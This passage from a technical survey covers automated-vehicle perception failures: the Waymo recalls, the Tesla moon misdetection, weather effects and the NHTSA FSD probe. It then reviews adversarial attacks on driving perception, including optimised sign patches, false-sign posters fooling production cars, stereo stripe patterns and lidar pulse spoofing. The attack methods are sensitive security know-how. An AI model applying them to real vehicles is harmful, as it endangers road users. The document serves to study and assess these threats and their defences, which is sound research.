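In April 2024, six Waymo cars got stuck behind cones by a Highway 101 on-ramp in San Francisco. Waymo told The San Francisco Standard that the first car had pulled over there to get out of traffic and that other vehicles, some with human drivers, had followed it (*Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp*, 2024). The first car couldn't leave because its only other route was the freeway, which Waymo's cars then used only with a human driver. Nothing in this account shows a misdetection.

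Waymo began installing the June remedy on 16 June 2026, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every affected car by 29 June. Cars later entered closed lanes again. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other US markets, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

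The DMV cited the Burlingame construction zone and a second incident the next day. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that in the second incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which officers deliberately slow the traffic behind them. The software may have detected the patrol vehicles correctly but failed to recognize the traffic break. Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can both detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

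On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies reports that it covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Waymo says the fault arises in unusual circumstances and has caused no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. As of 20 November, the company was still developing a remedy. The autumn incidents leave little doubt that the fleet repeatedly entered closed lanes, but they don't show that a single trigger was responsible or how much perception contributed.

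Waymo filed another recall the same day, over how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026, one of its cars detected an officer and obeyed the signal to stop, but crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. Once the car could no longer detect the officer, it wrongly disregarded the signal. The junction looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo had finished updating its cars by 6 November. Unlike the closed-lane recall, this one is based on a single reported collision.

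### The moon as a yellow traffic light

A detector can also report a traffic light where there is none. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of traffic-light detectors, mentions a Tesla on Autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow light and slowed unexpectedly at highway speed. A driver's video made the case known in 2021.

In a single image, the moon can closely resemble a yellow traffic light. The moon is about half a degree wide, the same apparent size as a 30-centimetre traffic-light lens 33 metres away, and both would be discs about 15 pixels across in the example camera. A low moon often looks yellow because the atmosphere scatters away more of its blue light. At night, the dark housing around a real signal may be invisible against the sky.

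A moving car could distinguish a traffic signal from the moon by tracking the size of the image. At 30 metres per second, the car would reach a signal 33 metres away in about a second, and the signal's image would grow quickly while the moon's would stay the same size. A lidar would also receive returns from a signal's housing and none from the moon, and a map could show that a freeway had no traffic lights. A detector that examines each frame separately uses none of this information, so it can keep mistaking the moon for a signal while the moon is in view.

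The Tesla's perception software was clearly at fault, since it mistook a low moon for a yellow light. The error repeated across successive frames, but a video of one drive can't show how often the software makes this mistake or whether other Teslas made it too.

### Glare, fog and smoke

Glare, fog and smoke degrade the sensor signal. Sun shining into a camera can saturate part of the sensor, which erases every edge in that area. Light scattered inside the lens also reduces contrast in the rest of the image. A shorter exposure recovers some of the bright area but darkens the shadows, which may hide a vehicle.

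Fog reduces contrast with distance. If an object's contrast at close range is C₀, then at distance d it is

C = C₀ × e^(−βd)

where β measures how strongly the fog scatters light. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, β is about 0.03 per metre. An object 50 metres away then keeps 22% of its contrast. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so only 5% as much power returns from that object as in clear air. Fog has little effect on automotive radar, whose wavelength of about four millimetres is hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet.

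Lu and colleagues tested four traffic-light detectors on labelled photographs that they had altered in 12 ways, seven of which imitated weather or camera problems, including fog, lens flare and overexposure. The detectors' mean average precision, a score that reflects both missed lights and false detections, fell by 39.8% on the altered images.

That figure doesn't isolate the effect of poor visibility, because the other five changes moved, added, rotated, resized or recoloured the lights. The score also penalises slightly misplaced boxes. If fog shifts the predicted box for a ten-pixel-wide light sideways by two pixels, the box's IoU is 0.67 and it fails six of the ten IoU thresholds used in the score, even though the detector found the light. The researchers also judged 27.9% of the synthetic images unnatural, but reported that these had little effect on the models' performance.

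Thick smoke may hide a vehicle from cameras and lidar, but it can also reflect enough laser pulses to look like a solid object, which would make a car stop unnecessarily. In July 2026, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled its software over heavy smoke. Campbell (2026), in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*, notes that NHTSA had recently called on companies to improve how their cars respond in emergencies. The word "confused" in the title could refer to a missed obstacle, a false one or a bad decision about smoke that the sensors had correctly detected, so it doesn't establish a perception fault or repeated failures.

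Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but requires the driver to watch the road and intervene. It relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead. It therefore has to recognise when they no longer provide a usable view, because when the detector finds no vehicle in an image, the road may be empty or a vehicle may be hidden. Tesla's degradation detection system is supposed to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver in time. At 105 km/h, a car covers 50 metres in 1.7 seconds, so a warning is of little use if it comes when an obstacle becomes visible at that distance.

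NHTSA opened an inquiry into FSD collisions in reduced visibility in October 2024, after four reported crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. The inquiry covered 2,410,002 vehicles (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, usually its last step before it closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis focuses on whether the system can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver early enough to respond (NHTSA, *EA26002 Open Resume*, 2026).

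By then NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, and its inquiry covered about 3.2 million vehicles. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports that the agency was also reviewing six more incidents. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency as saying that Tesla's answers revealed further crashes, and that in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the warning system, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

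These findings suggest two perception failures, since the software missed vehicles and also failed to recognise that its view was poor. They are preliminary, because NHTSA has not yet determined that a defect exists. Similar crashes in glare, fog and dust are evidence that the failures repeat, but calculating a failure rate would require knowing how often FSD drove in such conditions without crashing. NHTSA also believes that crashes may have been under-reported because of limitations in how Tesla labelled its data.

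The role of the missing radar is also unproven. Tesla began removing radar from new cars in 2021. Radar can detect a vehicle through fog, but it only helps if the software uses the detection. In the Williston crash, the emergency brake could engage only if the camera and radar agreed.

In the latest known official step, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) on 2 July. 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Electrek's account of the 24 requests, which Tesla had to answer by 12 August. NHTSA asked for records related to an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us" and which might show what the company knew about the limits of cameras. It also asked about a 2024 change that turned FSD's degraded-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound.

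## Patterns designed to make a camera system fail

An attacker can compute a pattern that makes a perception model fail, print it and put it beside the road. Researchers have used such patterns to hide a stop sign from one production car and to make other production cars display signs that weren't there. But many patterns fail on models other than the one they were designed to fool, so a high success rate in a laboratory may be a poor predictor of success against cars on the road.

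### How an optimiser finds a pattern

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss. In its simplest form, the attacker solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

where f is the model, x the image, y the correct label and δ the change. The bound ε limits how far any pixel value may move, so that people still recognise the picture. The attacker calculates the gradient, which shows how quickly the loss rises as each pixel value changes, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats this many times. To force one particular wrong label, the attacker increases the probability of that label instead.

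A simplified classifier shows why tiny changes to an image can cause a misreading. Suppose it receives a sign as 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. It multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05 and adds the results to get the logarithm of the odds for "stop". If an attacker shifts every number by 0.03 in whichever direction lowers the sum, the sum falls by 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 4.6, which turns odds of 100 to 1 into even odds. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by only 0.08. Real networks are not simple sums, but they also combine many small contributions, which helps explain why an optimised pattern can work when random noise does not.

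An attacker can't alter every pixel a car's camera records, so a patch confines the change to a small area. The patch is limited in size and position but not in how much it changes each pixel, so it can use any colour a printer can produce.

### Making the pattern survive outdoors

A pattern computed for one picture often stops working when the picture is slightly rotated, resized or darkened. According to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), this problem led some researchers to conclude that physical attacks were not a real threat. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved much of it by including such changes in the optimisation:

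maximise E[log P(y_target | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x′ is the altered object, t is a random transformation such as a new distance, angle or light level, and E is the average over all the transformations the attacker expects. The distance d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets how much that difference counts against the pattern. At each step, the program draws new transformations and adjusts the pattern to work better on average across them.

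Suppose a specialised pattern gives the target label a probability of 99% at 10 metres, 5% at 20 metres and 2% at 30 metres, while a general pattern gives it 70% at all three. An attacker who considered only the 10-metre view would choose the specialised pattern. But its average log-probability over the three distances is −2.3, compared with −0.4 for the general pattern, so an attacker who maximised that average would choose the general one.

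Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a 3D-printed turtle whose surface they had optimised to be labelled "rifle". They photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. A standard image classifier, Inception-v3, labelled it a rifle in 82 photos, gave another wrong label in 16, and recognised a turtle in two. A baseball optimised to be labelled "espresso" got that label in 59 photos. They also found that making a pattern work under a wider range of conditions generally requires larger changes, which tend to be easier for people to notice.

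### The stop-sign stickers

The best-known attack on road signs comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, published at a conference in 2018. They combined synthetic changes with real photographs of signs at various distances and angles, because simulated changes can miss physical effects. Their objective was

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)]

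The mask M confines the change to chosen areas of the sign, and Tᵢ moves and turns the pattern to match the sign in each picture xᵢ. J is the loss for y*, the wrong label the attacker wants, so a lower J means a more successful attack. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce accurately.

Researchers made a classifier misclassify a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign by adding a few black and white stickers that resembled graffiti. The error occurred in all the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving car. The researchers had built the classifier themselves and knew its internals. It was correct on 91% of its ordinary test images. It received a cropped picture of the sign, so it did not have to find the sign in a street scene.

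That difference started a dispute over whether altered signs could fool detectors. To hide a sign from a detector, an attack has to suppress every candidate box that would reveal it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites experiments in which the original stickers did not fool the leading detectors of the time, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes adversarial signs as not currently dangerous to detectors. Eykholt's team had by then extended its method to a detector called YOLO, and other groups soon published their own attacks on detectors. The claim that detectors were safe therefore did not last, although the original stickers had not shown that detectors were vulnerable.

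Later work also suggests that the original classifiers were unusually easy to fool. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) trained eight network designs on two collections of signs, the American LISA and the German GTSRB. They computed attacks for each network, then printed stop signs for three of the designs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. The table shows how often each classifier gave the label the attacker wanted. The inconspicuous pattern resembles dirt or graffiti, while the visible one has fewer restrictions.

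| Classifier | Training signs | Inconspicuous pattern | Visible pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (Eykholt's design) | American | 100% | 100% |
| Small network (Eykholt's design) | German | 2% | 39% |
| Large network | American | 52% | 61% |
| Large network | German | 3% | 5% |
| Network with a spatial transformer | American | 0% | 0% |
| Network with a spatial transformer | German | 0% | 100% |

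The small network's result fell from 100% to 2% when only the training signs changed, although the attacker knew the model's internals in both cases. With a score of 0%, the classifier may still have misread the sign by choosing a different wrong label. In digital tests, general-purpose networks were mostly harder to fool than the small and large networks that researchers had used as standard targets for years.

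### Hidden signs, false signs and unknown models

A hiding attack lowers a detector's confidence in a real object below the detection threshold. A false-appearance attack makes the detector report an object that isn't there, for example by raising the score for "stop sign" on a poster that people see as art. An attacker can also make a detector mistake one sign for another. Related attacks target stereo depth, lidar and models that read text.

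A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate its gradient directly. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation for a software library, describes how a black-box attacker, who lacks this knowledge, can estimate the gradient from the model's outputs for many queries. This is impractical with a production car if each query means printing a pattern and driving past it. Attacks on cars therefore usually depend on transfer, in which the attacker optimises the pattern on a public model and hopes that it also works on the car's model.

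A patch optimised on one detector can also fool another, because models trained for the same task often learn similar features. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised one patch on two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested it on a third, SSD. On a general collection of photographs, SSD's mean average precision was 52% with plain white patches on the objects and 32% with the optimised patches. This drop was larger than the one for Faster R-CNN, even though the patch was optimised on Faster R-CNN. These figures come from patches pasted into digital images. For the physical tests, Zhu and colleagues published example pictures but no success rates.

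Other patterns work poorly against detectors they were not designed to fool. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) retested a false stop sign that another group had designed to fool the detector YOLOv3. It fooled YOLOv3 in 98.6% of 1,000 digital scenes, but fooled seven other detectors in only 0.5% to 20.4%.

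### Patches on people and on the road

A person can carry or wear a patch. An early example comes from a 2019 workshop paper by Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, which D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) cite in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*. The 2019 paper targeted person detection in surveillance cameras rather than in cars. Zhu and colleagues also photographed people indoors with and without their patches, but do not report how often detectors missed those people.

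Distance makes such an attack on a car harder. In the example camera from earlier sections, a patch 40 centimetres wide is about 66 pixels across at 10 metres and 17 at 40 metres. Zhu and colleagues' pattern has 300 by 300 pixels, so most of its detail would disappear at 40 metres. Clothing also folds and moves, which distorts the pattern. An attacker can include these distortions in the average, but each additional condition makes the pattern harder to optimise. Clothing can also carry a false-appearance pattern. Ma and colleagues suggest that a T-shirt could make a car detect a road sign beside a pedestrian.

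Road-surface patches target lane keeping by shifting the lines the software finds in the image, which shifts the car's path. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) summarises work by Sato and colleagues in which road patches made automated lane-centring systems leave the lane within a driver's reaction time. A small steering error is enough to do this. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres on each side. At 72 km/h, a heading error of two degrees brings it to the line in roughly 1.3 seconds.

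An attack on lane centring has an advantage over hiding a sign, because a brief error can shift the car's position before the pattern leaves the camera's view. But the size of the shift depends on how the software combines successive frames and limits steering, so a result for one system doesn't show that another would leave its lane.

### Testing production cars

Before 2024, researchers had tested physical sign attacks on very few production cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists only two such tests, each on a single model. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore tested four cars and presented the results at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2025.

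Wang and colleagues used four cars from a list of five: a 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and a 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They don't say which four, and call them C1 to C4. C1 recognised stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised speed limits, and C2 recognised both.

Wang and colleagues chose three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. One was RP2, a version of Eykholt's method for detectors. The others were SIB, from 2019, and FTE, from 2022. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with their advice. In tests that followed the original set-ups, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE had nearly the same success rates as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB did better.

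The researchers optimised each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and attached the printed patches to a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. They drove each car towards the signs at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign.

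Combining three attacks, two public detectors and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 tests, each run three times. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

| Car and sign | Attacks tested | Attacks that hid the sign | Car remembered a sign for 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | 6 | 0 | No |
| C2, stop | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| C2, 25 mph | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C3, 25 mph | 6 | 0 | Yes |
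| C4, 25 mph | 6 | 0 | Yes |

The two successful attacks, RP2 optimised on Faster R-CNN and SIB optimised on YOLOv5, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. Both failed completely when optimised on a different public detector. Overall, 6.67% of the attacks succeeded, while the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%.

The original transfer rates poorly predicted which attack would work. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but hid a stop sign from a production car every time. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and its designers had reported success against one unnamed production car. It failed in every run on all four cars.

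Each test had only three runs, so an attack that succeeded half the time would still fail all three in one test out of eight. Wang and colleagues point out that each run gives the car many opportunities to detect the sign, yet no test had mixed results. The results therefore look stable under the conditions tested, but all the runs took place in bright sunshine at walking pace.

They also estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure counts every car sold by the five brands on their list, including one they didn't test. Without that brand, their sales figures give a share of about 19% to 30%, depending on which brand it was. Even this range assumes that one model represents all the cars a brand sells.

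### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory helped to defeat the attacks. To test this, they stopped each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 acted as if the sign were still there in every run, while C1 never did. Ordinary tracking typically keeps an undetected object for no more than about three seconds. The three cars seemed to store the sign's location until they had passed it, which the researchers call spatial memorisation.

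This makes hiding a sign harder, because the car needs to detect it only once during the whole approach. It makes a false sign easier, because a single false detection may be enough. Suppose an approach contains m periods, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and an attack succeeds in each period with probability p. If the periods are independent, then

chance of hiding a real sign = pᵐ

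chance of showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If each attack has a p = 50% chance of succeeding in any one frame, then over m = 5 frames the chance of hiding a sign is 3% and the chance of showing a false one is 97%. A study that averages over frames would report 50% for both attacks.

In their full version, Wang and colleagues let the success rate vary with distance. If a car detects a sign from distance d, travels at speed v and takes time t to memorise the sign, then m = d ÷ (v × t). They measured the three hiding attacks outdoors on research detectors and averaged the estimates over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorisation times of 0.05 to 1 second.

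| Attack | Frames hidden, model known | Estimated success with memory, model known | Frames hidden, other models | Estimated success with memory, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An average success rate can mislead because an attack's effect can vary with distance. FTE hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within five metres but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres. A car with memory would almost certainly detect the sign in that second range and still display it when FTE started working again.

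Memory has the opposite effect on false signs. Wang and colleagues estimate that a false-appearance attack from the researchers who designed SIB would succeed against a system with memory 87.6% of the time on a known model and 64.2% on others, although it worked in fewer individual frames than the hiding attack did.

These estimates assume that successes in different periods are independent, which is doubtful for a systematic error. If a pattern works throughout the approach in one kind of light and never in another, an average success rate of 50% could mean that it works completely on half of all approaches. Multiplying the rates would then greatly underestimate how often the hiding attack succeeds.

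Memory also can't fully explain the results on production cars. All six attacks on C1 failed even though it had no such memory, and both successful attacks were on C2, which did have it. The simplest explanation for C1 is that the patterns didn't transfer to its detector. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as a potential major factor, and their evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

The low speed may have made the attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic, so the failures on cars with memory don't rule out success at normal speeds. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with 3.7 seconds at 30 mph. If a car needs one second to memorise a sign and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, the formula gives the attack a 9% chance of success at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph.

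The study undermines two common inferences from academic models: that a pattern with a high success rate on one detector will work on a production car, and that a pattern with a high average success rate over frames will keep a sign hidden for a whole approach. A low transfer rate isn't evidence of safety either, since RP2 did better against C2 than its original results suggested.

### False signs on production cars

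Ma and colleagues, including two members of Wang's team, later tested the false-appearance attacks that Wang's team had expected to be easier. They used an image generator to design posters that people would see as art or advertising but a car would recognise as a sign. The generator's objective rewarded images that the detector recognised as the sign and penalised those that looked too much like the real one.

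The designs were printed as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed from up to 30 metres away, with a camera configured like those in Baidu's Apollo driving system. YOLOv5, the model used to create the designs, detected the intended sign in 83.3% of frames overall. For the false stop sign, the rate was 85.4% in sunshine and 47.8% at night. For a false 5 km/h speed limit sign, it was more than 96% in all light conditions.

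The false stop sign transferred well to six other detectors, with an average success rate of about 90% in sunshine when the camera faced the poster. But the results depended on the test. One detector, DETR, detected a stop sign in 99% of the outdoor frames but in only 42% of digital scenes with varied backgrounds, sizes and rotations.

Ma and colleagues then tested two production cars from different leading brands, driving each past the posters ten times per setup. They moved the car away from the site between runs so that a sign stored in its memory would not affect the next run. One car displayed the false 5 km/h limit, and the other a warning about children crossing. The overall success rate was 97%, whether the poster stood in front of the car or to the side.

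This result is strong evidence that a printed pattern can fool a production car's sign recognition even when the attacker has no access to its model. It doesn't contradict the 6.67% success rate in the earlier study, because making a car miss a sign is a different task from making it detect one that isn't there. The cars, signs and design methods also differed, so the gap between 97% and 6.67% doesn't measure the effect of sign memory.

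The posters may have succeeded partly because they resembled signs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% said a poster contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign. Only 41% thought the images were likely to appear in daily life. But resemblance alone doesn't explain the effect on research models. When the researchers removed the part of the objective that targets the detector, the success rate in digital tests fell to 0.9% for stop signs and 0.3% for speed limits.

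The success rate also covers only what the cars displayed, not how they drove. In a separate simulation, the new false stop sign made an automated car stop in all ten runs, while older patterns, including SIB's, never did. The simulated car recognised SIB's pattern only at short range, when there was little time to influence its decision. A single late detection might therefore put a false sign on a display without making a car stop.

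### Tests from 2026

Researchers have also tried to make patches less conspicuous. D'Urso and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create natural-looking patterns from pictures of a peacock, a dog and a bear, then attached the printed patterns to a stop sign in front of a stationary scale car. The car's detector, a small YOLOv5 model, was trained on the same images as the larger version they used to design the patterns, which made the attack easier than one on an unknown car.

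For each arrangement, they recorded the detector's confidence in "stop" for 15 seconds. They also tested plain white and black squares, to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the sign. The table shows the results for the largest patches, averaged over three positions on the sign.

| Distance | Confidence without patch | Change with white square | Change with black square | Change with natural-looking patterns |
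|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.29 to −0.31 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 to −0.15 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 to −0.01 |

At 0.30 metres, most of the drop in confidence came from covering the sign, since a plain white square lowered confidence by 0.27. At 0.60 metres, the black square had a larger effect than any of the patterns, and at 0.90 metres the patterns had almost no effect. A moving car that keeps earlier sign detections in memory would probably detect the sign before getting close enough for the patch to matter. Without the plain squares for comparison, the whole drop could have seemed to come from the optimised patterns.

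*AdROD* (2026), a paper about a defence, reports a larger test of printed signs, including recordings from a car travelling at 20 km/h. At ten frames per second, the car moved about 0.56 metres between frames. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that a car breaks a traffic rule only if the detector misses the sign over several frames.

Other researchers now target complete driving models. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests patches on four end-to-end planners, using recorded driving data. On one representative recording, a patch designed to cause a collision succeeded against all four. Over all the recordings, however, it lowered the driving score of one planner, GTRS-Dense, by at most 3.3%. A random texture also counted as a complete success against one planner on the representative recording, although it didn't change the collision rate. A success rate can therefore depend heavily on how researchers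 define success.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a patch displayed on a screen carried by another vehicle. The attacker drives in front of the victim's car and changes the pattern to steer it along a chosen route. The attack worked in a simulator and on a DonkeyCar, a small model vehicle. These tests show that an attacker could control more than a single detection, but not that the attack would work on a production car with several sensors and a separate safety check.

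### How serious the threat is

These patterns are a concern because anyone can print a poster, and a pattern that fools one car is likely to fool others with the same camera and software under similar conditions. An attacker doesn't need a pattern that works on every model. Two of the six stop-sign attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on C2 worked. They tested 14 signs three times each in a little over two hours per car, so someone who rented the right car could try a dozen patterns in an afternoon.

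An attacker can't be sure a pattern will work without testing it, and a pattern that passes the test may still fail at another speed or in different light. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) adds that a patch on a sign usually has to stay in place for a long time, where other road users can notice it. Someone who only wants to cause a crash could cover or remove the sign instead, which would also affect human drivers. Optimised patterns are most useful to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, and false-appearance posters are better for this than stickers on a stop sign because they leave the real signs untouched.

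All these results come from researchers' own tests, so they don't measure how often anyone attacks cars in traffic. They also apply only to the software versions tested. Wang and colleagues reported their findings to the manufacturers of all four cars, and an update to C2's detector could stop both successful patterns from working or make the detector vulnerable to one that had failed.

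## Attacks on distance measurement and on models that read text

A perception system can recognise a car correctly but misjudge its distance. This can be as bad as missing the car, because the planner brakes later if a car 10 metres away seems to be 30 metres away. Attackers can cause such errors with stripes, lasers, mirrors or tape over a sensor. A newer attack uses ordinary words on a sign and works only on models that can read text.

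### Why repeating stripes mislead a pair of cameras

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. A nearby object appears at clearly different places in the two images, and a distant one at almost the same place. The distance is

Z = f × B ÷ d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the separation of the lenses, and d is the shift between the two images in pixels. With the 1,660-pixel focal length of the earlier examples and lenses 12 centimetres apart, a car 10 metres away has a shift of 19.9 pixels. An error of one pixel changes the result by about half a metre at that distance, and by four or five metres at 30 metres.

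To find the shift, the software takes a small area of the left image and compares it with areas of the right image at many candidate shifts. It then picks the shift with the lowest matching cost, a measure of how much the two areas differ. A number plate or a wheel usually gives one good match. If the surface has upright stripes that repeat every s pixels, however, the cost repeats too. *DepthVanish* (2025), a study of patches that disrupt stereo depth, expresses this as

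C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n × s)

where C is the cost at pixel x and n is any whole number. Suppose the back of the car has stripes that repeat every four centimetres, which is 6.64 pixels at 10 metres. The software then has several equally good matches to choose from.

| Match | Shift | Calculated distance |
|---|---|---|
| One stripe too many | 26.6 pixels | 7.5 m |
| Correct | 19.9 pixels | 10 m |
| One stripe too few | 13.3 pixels | 15 m |
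| Two stripes too few | 6.6 pixels | 30 m |

As the car approaches, the stripes and the shift grow in the same proportion, so the error factor stays constant. A match that is one stripe too high puts this surface at three quarters of its true distance throughout the approach. An attacker can change the factor by changing the width of the stripes.

The pixel grid can also make the wrong match look better than the right one. If the true shift is 19.5 pixels and the stripes repeat every 6.5 pixels, the correct match falls halfway between 19 and 20, while a false one falls exactly on 26. An algorithm that compares only whole-pixel shifts will find a closer match at 26.

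Stripes don't always fool a stereo model. In one *DepthVanish* example, the model estimated a distance of 7.1 metres to a patch with a plain repeated pattern that was 7 metres away. This is probably because the patch's edges and surroundings don't repeat, so a model that combines evidence from a wide area can still find the correct match. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that patterns optimised for one stereo model also tend to work poorly on others. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes an optimised texture that covers an object's surface and makes its apparent depth merge with the background. In complete driving software, this texture led to missed obstacles and faulty paths.

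### The stripe attack on commercial cameras

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, report that simple repeating patterns are enough to control the measured distance of a real obstacle, with no need for machine learning to design them. They trace the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and to their calibration. They tested:

- two widely used matching algorithms, BM and SGBM
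- three neural networks, PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch
- SGM-DDC, a model that combines stereo images with lidar
- two commercial stereo cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made the software judge part of the vehicle to be closer than it was. In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular automated-driving framework. On the ZED2 stereo camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In the driving simulator CARLA, the attack worked at up to 40 km/h, a speed at which a car covers 5.6 metres in half a second.

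The range of algorithms, networks and cameras affected is good evidence that the weakness lies in stereo matching generally and not in one product. It also suggests that the patch in *DepthVanish* failed because its pattern was wrong for the model, not because neural networks are immune. The figures of 20 and 12 metres are maximum displacements, so they don't describe a typical attack. The braking test shows that a false short distance can stop a car unnecessarily. A false long distance could make a car brake too late, which is more dangerous, but the test provides no evidence of late braking. Both cameras are general-purpose products for robots and developers, so a production car's stereo system might respond differently.

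Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that the same errors can happen without an attacker, for example with the regular bars of a fence. Stripes are therefore a potential triggering condition under ISO 21448 as well as a security problem, though the study doesn't estimate how often a fence causes a dangerous error.

Existing defences didn't stop the attack, so Bhupathiraju and colleagues developed a defence that uses similarity scores. If several shifts between the two camera images match almost equally well, the software can recognise the ambiguity instead of trusting the slightly better score. This addresses repeated patterns but not every attack on stereo depth. *DoubleStar*, an older attack, shone two light sources at ZED and RealSense cameras to produce false obstacles, partly through lens flare.

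### False and missing lidar points

Lidar measures distance without matching images, so stripes don't confuse it in this way. Instead, an attacker can interfere with the timing of its pulses. The sensor calculates

R = c × t ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between sending a pulse and receiving its reflection. Each nanosecond corresponds to 15 centimetres. To create a false point 10 metres away, an attacker has to send a pulse of the right wavelength that reaches the sensor 67 nanoseconds after the sensor fires.

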